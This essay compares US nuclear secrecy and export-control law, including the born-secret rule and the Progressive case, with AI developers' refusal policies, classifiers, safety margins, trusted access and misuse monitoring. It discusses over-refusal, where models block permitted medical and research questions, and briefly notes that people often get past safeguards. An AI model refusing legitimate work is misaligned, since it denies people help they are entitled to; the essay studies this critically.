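# What controls on secret and exportable knowledge suggest for AI refusal policies

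## How states control knowledge and how AI models refuse

A refusal policy consists of a developer's rules on what its AI model will not answer and the training, filters and account checks that enforce them. The strictest rules concern knowledge that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a serious cyberattack. Governments have dealt with a similar problem since the 1940s. They have made facts about nuclear weapons secret by law, gone to court to stop a magazine article, and required engineers to get permission before sharing certain know-how with foreigners. Their choices and mistakes are on public record, and AI developers now face many of the same choices with much less time to make them.

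Suppose three people ask the same model how a manufacturer grows the virus for a live vaccine. One is a student revising for an exam, another is a virologist whose laboratory holds every permit its work requires, and the third is known to the developer only by an email address. The textbook answer is harmless, but follow-up questions soon reach work that few people should do unsupervised, because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A rule for this conversation has to settle what it covers, who may have the answer and who decides. A rule based only on the wording of the questions must treat all three people alike.

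When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model, so all three people would have got their answer from that one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published that August, reports that far more health and educational questions now reach the stronger model, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to the weaker one. The textbook question should therefore pass for everyone. Once the conversation turns to bench work, all three people lose the stronger model, including the virologist, who has the best reason to ask. Anthropic has since let life scientists apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic made these decisions itself, but on 12 June, three days after the release, a US export-control order led it to suspend the model for everyone until 1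 July, as described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### The layers of a refusal policy

Developers filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and researchers are trying to make models unlearn particular facts after training. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argues that filtering is not enough. Much of the relevant material is also useful in medicine and security, so removing all of it would badly damage the model. A model can also combine harmless knowledge from different fields into an ability that no single document taught it. Developers therefore mostly leave the knowledge in and control the model's output, using several layers of controls because they expect each layer to fail sometimes.

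Trained refusals are part of the model itself. After a model has learned from its initial training text, the developer trains it further on examples of the behaviour it wants, some of which pair a dangerous request with a refusal. People, or another AI system following a written set of principles, then compare the model's answers, and more training makes the model favour the preferred ones. The model learns to refuse but keeps the dangerous knowledge, and later training can weaken its tendency to refuse. If that tendency is too strong, the model starts to decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as ordinary medical questions, which is called over-refusal. Reducing one type of error does not have to increase the other by the same amount. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refused fewer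 harmless ones.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. If it reads the answer as the model writes it, it can stop the answer partway. Anthropic builds the classifier's training examples from a "constitution", a collection of rules on which content to block and which to allow. The classifier blocks both clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones. Anthropic also blocks a band of requests that it knows are probably innocent, so that a harmful request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. It calls this band a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

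The August change narrowed the margin for biology, and the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. That figure does not measure how many dangerous requests now get through, and Anthropic said only in general terms that the new classifier still triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

Account-level access takes into account who the user is. Under trusted access, vetted users get answers or models that the general public does not. Organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. If approved, they may use the models only for the work in their application, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Approved uses include institutionally supervised education, so the student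 in the example might get access through a university but is unlikely to get it alone. One reason for such schemes is that OpenAI's standard safeguards, according to the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

Anthropic makes the same distinction with two products. Its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, as one underlying model. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can apply for Mythos.

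Monitoring after an exchange is useful because it can take context into account. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases in which the company investigated users and banned their accounts. In one, a classifier had already blocked every request, but the combination of the request and a link to a military research institute prompted a wider investigation. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists meant harm. It also admitted that the operator was back within days of the ban, so an account ban is a weaker sanction than it sounds.

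OpenAI listed much the same safeguards for GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine such layers, yet people who try to get past them still succeed at a high rate. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring also normally run on the developer's own computers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, and whoever does so can run it without these safeguards, however well they are tuned.

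### Why knowledge is harder to control than materials

Controls on materials work because the materials are scarce and countable. Plutonium comes from a small number of large plants, inspectors can weigh and seal it, and customs officers can stop a shipment by seizing it. Copying a document leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't reveal the copy, and nobody can recall knowledge once it is out. Zhang and Henderson make this point about open-weight models in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University post on nuclear secrecy law. If a developer releases a model that contains secret data, they write, the data is "permanently in the wild".

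Secret knowledge can also be rediscovered without a leak. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and whose work the government then classified. They expect models to approach the legal threshold as they approach the ability of a physics undergraduate. That now looks like a low bar, since Anthropic reported in August that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

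The main difficulty for a refusal policy is that dangerous knowledge usually has many innocent uses. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A rule against helping people isolate toxins would have blocked that work, and the wording of the request alone would not have shown that it would lead to a medicine.

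These properties give developers less reason to guard single facts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against extended help with a weapons project, beyond what people could already do without a language model. It did not intend them to block commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. On this view, models should withhold uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with other available sources. Refusing to repeat facts found in any library gives almost no protection and frustrates students.

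Some differences between a model and a secret document help the developer, though. The weights of a large model are a very big file, which makes them hard to move unnoticed, a little like plutonium. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so a thief would need a long and conspicuous transfer. A developer that keeps its weights private can also see each question as it arrives and change its refusal rules for every user overnight. No government ever had that much control over a printed book, although the developer's control covers only future answers.

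### Export-control vocabulary and four precedents

Export control law requires a government's permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go abroad. This permission, called a licence, typically covers a particular item for a particular recipient and use. Items are "dual use" if they have both civilian and military uses. A fermenter, for example, can be used in a vaccine plant or a weapons plant. The label makes the buyer and their purpose relevant but does not forbid a sale, and many dual-use sales need no licence. AI developers have borrowed the term for requests that could serve good or harmful ends, but with a stricter default. In August, Fable 5 sent dual-use biology requests to a weaker model regardless of who was asking.

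Export law came to cover knowledge through its controls on goods. Controlled technology is information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Passing it on by speech, email, download or teaching, without shipping any goods, is an intangible technology transfer. If the recipient is a foreign national inside the United States, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The published-information exclusion exempts information already available to the public. Catch-all controls also require a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows or is told of a weapons use. In the United States, the Commerce Department can tell an exporter by sending an is-informed letter, a notice that the company needs a licence for specified exports.

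| Precedent | Date | What triggers control | What is exempt | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-secret rule (Atomic Energy Act) | 1946, rewritten 1954 | The information falls within Restricted Data, whoever produced it | Information the government has declassified | Energy Department, with the Justice Department in court |
| *United States v. Progressive* | 1979 | A planned article on the hydrogen bomb joined public facts in a new way | No exemption for public sources as such | A federal judge, at the government's request |
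| Australia Group | 1985 | Export of listed chemicals, biological agents, equipment or related technology | Public-domain information and basic research | Each member government, under its own law |
| Deemed-export rule | 1994 | Release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States | Published information and fundamental research | Commerce Department |

The exemptions column matters most for AI. Models learn largely from public text. Export law would not restrict most of what they repeat from that text, but under the nuclear rules a public source is no defence. An answer that a model assembles entirely from published facts, but that nobody has published before, falls between the two.

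### State command and company rule

In all four precedents, the state can punish violations. Zhang and Henderson explain that under the Atomic Energy Act, a person faces fines and prison for communicating Restricted Data (the US legal category for information on nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material) with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe the data will be used to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to do this.

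Most refusals by AI models enforce a company's rules about its own product, not a law. A user who asks Fable a forbidden question has usually committed no offence, and the model's refusal has no legal effect outside the conversation. Even trusted access is governed by a contract. OpenAI may suspend a customer "in its sole discretion" and without a refund, and it can change the terms by posting an update.

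A company rule has less reach than a law. The state can bind everyone in its territory, including a person who worked the secret out unaided, while a developer binds only its own customers, and a user it refuses may get the answer from a competitor. But the developer faces far fewer legal limits. A government order that stops speech before publication, called a prior restraint, has to survive the First Amendment, whereas a company can decline to write a paragraph without meeting that test, and the user generally has no legal right to the paragraph.

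AI developers have reason not to copy the prohibitions in secrecy and export law wholesale. Those laws also include statutory definitions, exemptions and some recourse to the courts, which limit what officials can do. A developer that borrows only the prohibitions gets the state's breadth of control without those limits. For ordinary questions, a refusal does much less damage than a criminal statute because it closes only one source among many. That defense weakens as models improve, because developers justify their strictest refusals by saying that the model offers help people could not find anywhere else. If that is true, a virologist doing legitimate research cannot find that help elsewhere either.

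The separation between the two kinds of rule is not complete, as the June order showed, and Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may well cover what a model writes about nuclear weapons. Still, in the ordinary case the developer has to make the decisions itself. There are eight of them, and the later ones lean on the earlier:

1. What counts as forbidden, and does it matter who produced the information? The born-secret rule is the oldest attempt at an answer.
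2. Does the policy cover compilation, the joining of individually harmless or public facts into something treated as sensitive? The *Progressive* judge had to rule on this.
3. Who keeps the list of forbidden subjects current, and how do rival developers keep their lists in step? Governments use the Australia Group for this.
4. Who may receive an answer that others may not? The deemed-export rule sorts people by nationality.
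5. Who is responsible when a model discloses something it should have withheld?
6. How can a model decline without confirming the secret, and without turning away the student?
7. How can someone whom the policy blocks challenge the decision?
8. How would anyone find out whether withholding the knowledge made a difference?

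## Defining what is forbidden under the born-secret rule

A developer can forbid a whole subject or particular items. To forbid a subject, it writes a definition, such as help with growing dangerous pathogens, and its model refuses everything that fits the definition until someone decides to allow part of it. To forbid items, it has reviewers examine particular organisms, methods and questions and list the dangerous ones, and its model answers anything not on the list. If a laboratory method that fits the definition was published last week and nobody at the company has heard of it, the model will refuse to explain it under the first approach but will explain it under the second.

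The US government uses both designs. Most military and diplomatic information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. For information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, Congress instead wrote a definition, and anything that fits it is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it.

### Why Congress chose a definition

Scientists started with case-by-case review. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. By June 1940, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a committee was reading fission papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. The papers kept their original dates so that nobody lost credit. The scientists did this without government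 urging, which makes their committee a closer precedent for a company's refusal policy than any of the laws that followed.

Senator McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. Early in 1946 they also learned of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada, and they thought the existing Espionage Act was too weak. The law they passed that August covered weapons, power and science together, because Congress had come to regard them as largely inseparable. It named the whole category Restricted Data, and Congress revised the definition in 1954.

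| Subject | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All data on their "manufacture or utilization" | Adds their "design" |
| Nuclear material | All data on producing "fissionable material" | All data on producing "special nuclear material" |
| Energy | All data on using that material to produce "power" | All data on using it to produce "energy" |
| Left out | Data whose publication would not "adversely affect" defence and security, in the Atomic Energy Commission's judgment | Data that the Commission has declassified or removed from the category |

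The weapons part has no threshold, so its wording covers a general remark about how a weapon works as well as a blueprint. The material part covers making plutonium and enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the kind of uranium that best sustains a chain reaction. Power stations need enriched uranium too, so a company with no interest in bombs can fall under this part. The energy part extends to the civilian use of nuclear fuel. "Data" is also broad, and the Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* defines it as "all information".

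None of the three parts depends on where the information came from, who worked it out or how much harm it could do, whereas ordinary classification depends on all of these. Under the presidential order that governs ordinary classification, an official must first find that release would damage national security. The government must also normally own or control the information, as Aftergood (2007) notes in *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. Unlike ordinary secrets, which can lapse on a set date, Restricted Data never does.

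Quist points out that a private person could lawfully work out Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it without a security clearance. On this reading, the government cannot make information Restricted Data and can only release it. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer whom Quist quotes, said the doctrine gave people in that job "unanswerable authority".

### How information leaves the category

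Because the definition is so broad, its effect depends on the rules for releasing information. In 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission, whose classification powers the Energy Department now holds, could release data only if publication would do no harm to defence and security, a test that hardly any useful information could pass. Congress changed the test to "undue risk" in 1954 because it wanted American industry to build reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology abroad. The new test let officials accept a small risk for a large benefit. Congress also told the Commission to continuously review the whole category. The definition barely changed, but Quist credits the 1954 Act with eventually making much atomic information public.

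Data can also leave the Restricted Data category without being declassified. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move data about the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, is still classified, though soldiers can read it with ordinary military clearances. For decades, data moved this way could not be returned to the Restricted Data category. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for a way to return some of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, Chu's letter argued that Formerly Restricted Data included sensitive design information that deserved stricter protection. Congress later agreed, and the U.S. Code now lets the two departments return weapon-design data if the reasons for moving it have weakened, if it would be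 better protected as Restricted Data and if the return serves national security.

That power moves data between classified categories and does not apply to facts that officials have released to the public. Officials may classify new information in a subject they had declassified, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature. Even this more limited power went beyond earlier readings of the Act, under which declassification was final, according to Quist.

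### What the law punishes

The offences are much narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to give a foreign nation an advantage, faces up to life in prison. Until 1969 the penalty could be death. Someone who lacks that intent but has reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years. Acquiring the data with either intent is also a crime.

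People inside the system face a stricter rule. Current and former government employees, soldiers, contractors and licensees break the U.S. Code if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone not authorised to have it, whatever their motive. An outsider who repeats a fact within the definition, with no bad purpose and no reason to expect harm, commits neither of the communication offences. Congress thus defined the category very broadly and used the speaker's state of mind to decide whom to punish.

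The government can seek a court order before a crime is committed, and the court may grant one if the government makes the required showing. According to Quist, the government has litigated against an uncooperative private party only once, over the *Progressive* article in 1979.

A model's refusal is more like this court order than like the criminal law, because it blocks disclosure in advance, usually without an inquiry into the user's intent. The important difference is that the government needs a judge to issue the order.

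### How officials apply the definition

In daily work, reviewers apply the born-secret rule largely by checking documents against written lists. Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, sets out the procedure. When a scientist at a weapons laboratory finishes a report, a trained reviewer compares it with classification guides, which are written instructions that specify whether particular facts are classified and at what level. The reviewer may classify information only on the basis of a guide, a bulletin or an earlier document with marked passages. The Energy Department reviews its guides at least every five years and declassifies whatever no longer qualifies.

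If no guide covers a fact, the reviewer consults the agency's official for Restricted Data, who forwards the report to the Energy Department's Director of Classification. The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance settles the matter. If it does not, the Director must rule on the new information and report the result within 90 days of receiving it. Everyone must protect the report as Secret in the meantime. Until 2018 the interim level was Confidential, the lowest of the three classification levels. The Department of Energy (2018) raised it because most Restricted Data is Secret.

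In the same revision, the Department changed which documents people must submit. The old rule covered documents they believed might contain Restricted Data. The new one covers any document that potentially contains it, because the Department considered the holder's belief unreliable.

The Director starts by presuming that six areas are secret, including detailed weapon designs, the weak points of US weapons and the critical steps in making nuclear material. Fourteen areas are presumed open, including basic science, medicine, civilian power reactors apart from enrichment, and anything that concerns only health, safety or the environment. The Director then considers whether the fact is so widely known that classifying it would make the whole system look foolish, whether it would significantly help another country or terrorists towards a weapon, and whether publication would serve public debate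 or economic growth. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare anyone embarrassment or restrain competition. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the Director cannot classify the information.

A doubtful report is therefore secret while it awaits a ruling, but open if the ruling leaves the doubt unresolved. The deadline makes this arrangement tolerable.

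Quist thinks the Department may have no legal authority for its rule on "significant doubt". Under the Act, information that fits the definition is already Restricted Data, and the definition does not mention significant doubt. On this view, an official may ask whether a fact fits and whether it is safe to release, but may not decline to classify it simply because the case for secrecy is weak. This is a strong objection as a reading of the statute. Congress wrote the sweeping definition, and the Department moderated it by regulation, adding the presumptions, the deadlines and the rule on doubt.

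The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have ended Part 1045 after five years unless the Secretary extended it. The Department withdrew the rule on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a proposal with the same aim remains open. Letting Part 1045 expire would remove the limits on officials but keep the definition and the offences, which are in the statute. A developer that wants its policy to stay current should instead put an expiry date on each prohibition, so that the model goes back to answering if nobody renews the prohibition.

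### When private inventors fall under the definition

The government began applying the definition to outsiders early. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges at the Commission's request. Because the Commission could not list inventions that nobody had yet made, in 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes, the different forms of one element, to report it and receive instructions.

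At the end of 1997, the Department of Energy issued a rule limiting how privately generated information can be classified. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify it, and they must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The Department must announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but need not reveal any details. Secrecy News (2001) traced these conditions to public interest groups' objections to the idea that private research could be born secret.

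The first known use of the rule concerned SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers that Australian scientists developed in 1992. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that parts of it were Restricted Data. Officials said this was because the process could help make fuel for weapons as well as for power stations. They described the classification procedure as "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the result.

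Aftergood at first thought SILEX was the only such case, but he corrected this after hearing from officials, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of classification at the Department, remembered at least one earlier decision, about another laser-separation technology that resembled a known government method. Bryan Siebert, a predecessor, recalled that officials had also treated some laser-fusion work by the company KMS Fusion as classified in the early 1970s. Because even specialists had to reconstruct this history from the memories of retired and serving officials, any count of how often the government has used this power is a minimum.

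Companies and editors in these cases mostly complied when asked, so courts have hardly examined the power, which a review published by the Federation of American Scientists calls "constitutionally questionable". Compliance may also have depended on who was involved. A firm that wants to sell enrichment technology needs the government's goodwill, and SILEX's owners had little to gain from resisting. An independent researcher with no licence to protect might be less willing to comply.

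The number of people a definition affects also matters. In 2018 the Department said that very few private entities had access to Restricted Data, mainly permit holders and firms working on isotope separation. Part 1045 is worded more broadly and covers any person who generates information that might be Restricted Data, but in practice few outsiders do. A sweeping definition therefore burdens few people in this field, whereas an equally broad one in biology would affect a great many, most of them working on medicine, food or basic science.

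### How AI developers define forbidden help

AI developers have separate rules for what customers may do and what the model will answer, and the two differ considerably in breadth. The customer rules mostly forbid activities. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy bars making or designing weapons, and it names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and their precursors. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies bar developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI covers this conduct under broader headings such as terrorism and illegal activity, and allows exceptions for educational, scientific, documentary or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

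A chemist who isolates a component of snake venom to develop a drug breaks none of these rules, but may lose access to the stronger model because Anthropic's safety classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests partly by subject. For subjects that still go to the weaker model, such as toxicology, the rule resembles the definition of Restricted Data because it applies regardless of purpose and covers methods that no reviewer has considered.

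The uplift standard that Anthropic set for Claude Opus 4 is close to "undue risk", because it depends on what the answer would add. It fits the purpose better than a list of subjects does, but it is far harder to apply. Uplift depends on what the user already knows and what they will ask next, and a safety classifier reading one question has neither piece of information. The wide safety margin on Fable 5 seems to result from this difficulty, since developers end up blocking whatever looks similar when a rule depends on something the system cannot observe.

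The developers also differ from the nuclear regime in how they make exceptions. When the Energy Department declassifies a fact, everyone may have it. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly make exceptions for particular people, through trusted access, while Google's written exceptions depend on the content's purpose. Releasing a fact to everyone is the easiest to administer and helps a student whose only credential is an email address. Approving people is safer for dangerous information, but vetting is a poor substitute for removing harmless subjects from the forbidden category, because most people with an innocent question will never apply.

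The nuclear system and Anthropic both start by restricting doubtful cases. The Energy Department holds an unreviewed document as Secret, and Anthropic blocks ambiguous requests along with some that are probably innocent. In the nuclear system, a doubtful document then goes to a named official, who has a deadline and must release it if the doubt persists, whereas a blocked question to a model normally gets no ruling. Anthropic did loosen Fable 5's biology rules for everyone in August, which was equivalent to a large declassification. The steep fall in diverted requests is a fair measure of how much the first version had caught that Anthropic later decided it could allow.

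### Weighing a definition against a list

SILEX, a laser enrichment process, is the best evidence for defining what is forbidden instead of listing it. The legislators of 1946 could not have listed laser enrichment, which did not exist yet, but their phrase "production of fissionable material" covered it. The argument is stronger for AI models, because they can produce methods that nobody has written down. Lists lag behind new developments, and an attacker can learn from a published list which items worry the developer.

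The SILEX case needs some discounting, though, because the Energy Secretary announced the decision nine years after the inventors developed the technology. In practice an official had to notice the technology, match it to the definition and sign a document, even though in theory nobody had to decide anything. Safety classifiers match every request to a definition instantly, so AI developers get more from a broad definition than the government did. Mistakes in the definition also hurt developers more, because classifiers repeat them just as quickly.

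With a list, a user can find out whether a topic is covered, a reviewer can correct a single entry, and two staff members will usually apply it in the same way. These advantages explain why the nuclear system gradually moved towards guides and presumptions while keeping its sweeping definition in reserve. The boundary that Congress failed to draw around basic science in 1946 now appears in Part 1045 as a presumption, written by officials who had half a century of individual rulings to work from.

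Developers could therefore choose a different definition for each field. In nuclear weapon design, a definition covering the whole subject does little damage because very few members of the public have a legitimate need for detailed help. In biology, a list of specific agents and techniques is probably better, with the uplift standard applied to extended projects that the list doesn't anticipate. The risk is that a dangerous new method will get through before reviewers add it to the list. Monitoring can shorten that delay but not eliminate it, and a developer that finds the remaining risk unacceptable will have to accept more over-refusal.

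Whichever design a developer picks, it can copy the step that made the nuclear definition usable. Under Part 1045, the Director's ruling on a doubtful document goes into the guides, where appropriate, so the next reviewer need not decide the same question again. A developer could sample blocked requests each month, have a named specialist rule on each kind within 90 days, and add the answer to the rules the safety classifier learns from. If the specialist still has significant doubt that the block is needed, the model should start answering requests of that kind.

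## Judging answers assembled from public facts, and the Progressive case

A model can answer a dangerous question using only published facts. It can draw on a hundred papers about a hazardous process, drop the mistaken ones, put the rest in order and produce a page that nobody has written before. A list of forbidden items may miss that page because each fact in it may be harmless by itself. In 1979 a federal judge faced a similar case when the US government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The author said every fact in the article came from unclassified sources.

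### The article and the lawsuit

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who specialised in energy and nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson recount that, on assignment for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, he interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He finished it in late February 1979 under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the Energy Department a copy on 27 February and asked officials to check its technical accuracy, according to the district court's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979).

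The officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish, saying the article would injure the United States and help other countries. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, offered to help rewrite the classified portions so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day. The first judge disqualified himself, and on 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order. He later gave both sides until 26 March to collect affidavits (sworn written statements).

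*The Progressive* printed excerpts from them in its May issue as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own magazine article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, now supported the government. He wrote that the article's main concepts did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. Another government witness said that earlier publications mixed correct hints with incorrect ones. Countries with hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to develop them after a fission explosion, and government witnesses expected the article to shorten that time for others.

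The defence replied that if a freelancer could find all this, anyone could. One of its physicists thought that a physicist who carefully read an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the weapon, would quickly reach Morland's conclusions. Another estimated that the work would take hours, not years. A defence witness also argued that people who work with classified information are poor judges of what outsiders can deduce, because they already have the classified answers.

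Five of the defence's experts, all physicists, signed similar affidavits although none could lawfully read the article. The Justice Department refused security clearances to three of them before the hearing, and the other two declined clearance on principle. They could testify about what physicists generally knew, but could not compare it with what Morland had written. Warren considered appointing a panel of independent experts but decided that it would only add more opinions.

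### Why the judge granted the injunction

American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, and Warren accepted that the government carried a heavy burden. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had described a narrow exception that would let a government stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Court refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren adopted a test set out by two justices in that case, which requires the government to show grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm to the country.

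Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not protect *The Progressive*. The Vietnam study described events that were three to twenty years old. The government had offered no convincing reason why publishing the study would harm national security, only that it might cause some embarrassment. Most important, in his view, Congress had specifically prohibited communicating Restricted Data. The statute matters less than he suggested, because Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids. Warren also held that he could have issued the order without a statute, so his ruling depends mainly on his findings about harm.

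He made two distinct findings of this kind. The first was that the article contained some concepts he could not find in the public literature. The second was that, although scattered sources had already disclosed some of the article's contents, no publication had described the weapon so accurately and completely. On the second point, the government had argued that there was a danger in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

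Warren answered the argument about the freelancer by saying that Morland had needed skill to recognise which information mattered, ask the right questions and guess well. He compared Morland with the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few readers of *Life* could have done the same. Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the United States first exploded one. That count is weaker evidence than he thought, because he accepted that building the weapon would take a large industry and a team of skilled scientists, so many countries may have gone without it for lack of factories or money.

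The judge did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, though a later court could correct the mistake, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

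This reasoning stretches the word "immediate". An enemy who learns when a troopship sails can sink it that week. For the article to cause harm, some unnamed government had to read it, shorten a programme that would still take years, and then threaten to use the weapon or use it. The argument about unequal risks is also hard to limit. If the worst outcome is terrible enough, the argument supports refusing anything that might contribute to it, however slightly, because a user who gets no answer always loses less than a city would. To limit the argument, a developer has to estimate the answer's uplift and the chance that someone able to use it will ask, both of which Warren left vague.

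Warren tried to avoid granting the injunction. He proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists and two media representatives, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge, spend ten days negotiating over the disputed passages. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a settlement, warning that the same conflict could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously rejected mediation, according to a newspaper report of 28 March, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Warren then granted the injunction and ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article.

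### How the secret came out

In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. They had found that the government had declassified two weapons reports by mistake and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts the government called the essential secret. Warren still refused in a second ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), on 15 June. He followed a 1975 appeals court decision under which classified information enters the public domain only when officials disclose it, and held that a mistaken release, which officials had reversed on discovering it, did not count. He could not tell from the evidence whether any foreign scientist had read the reports.

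He also dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles that the defence submitted. They mentioned some of the concepts, but only as speculation, alongside other ideas that might or might not matter. Only Morland's article set out all three concepts accurately and in detail.

Warren's definition of "public" decided the motion. Because officials had not meant to put the report on an open library shelf, he did not consider it public, though a physicist would. AI developers cannot use his definition, since their training data contain much material whose official status they cannot check. They need a practical test, such as whether a person with ordinary search tools could find the information today.

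Meanwhile, outsiders were making the order pointless. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and listed published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and a Madison newspaper, *The Press Connection*, published it in full on 16 September.

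The next day, the government dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and a student newspaper in Berkeley, though a spokesman left open the possibility of further legal action, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. In the same issue, *Wrestling with Leviathan* counted more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least one of the concepts. That count supports the defence's claim that the pieces were easy to find, but it doesn't address Warren's objection to the complete account, since he had already accepted that some of the pieces were public.

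### Whether the law reaches a model's answers

Zhang and Henderson use the case to predict how courts would treat AI. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, they see "a high chance" of liability even if it assembled the explanation from public sources. On their reading, the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine suspect outputs. The form of the answer would make no difference, because the Energy Department's regulations define the matter its reviewers can classify to include electronic information, whether stored or in transit (eCFR, *Introduction* to Part 1045).

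Their most far-reaching suggestion is that an open-weight model may be born secret from the moment training encodes nuclear secrets that the public can retrieve from its weights. They add that perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would count, although a developer would struggle to separate them from the rest. If a developer keeps the weights private and its filters can stop the model from disclosing the information, only the outputs might be secret, so the filters would affect the model's legal status. A company that is about to publish its weights cannot rely on such filters, so it would have to look for the information before release.

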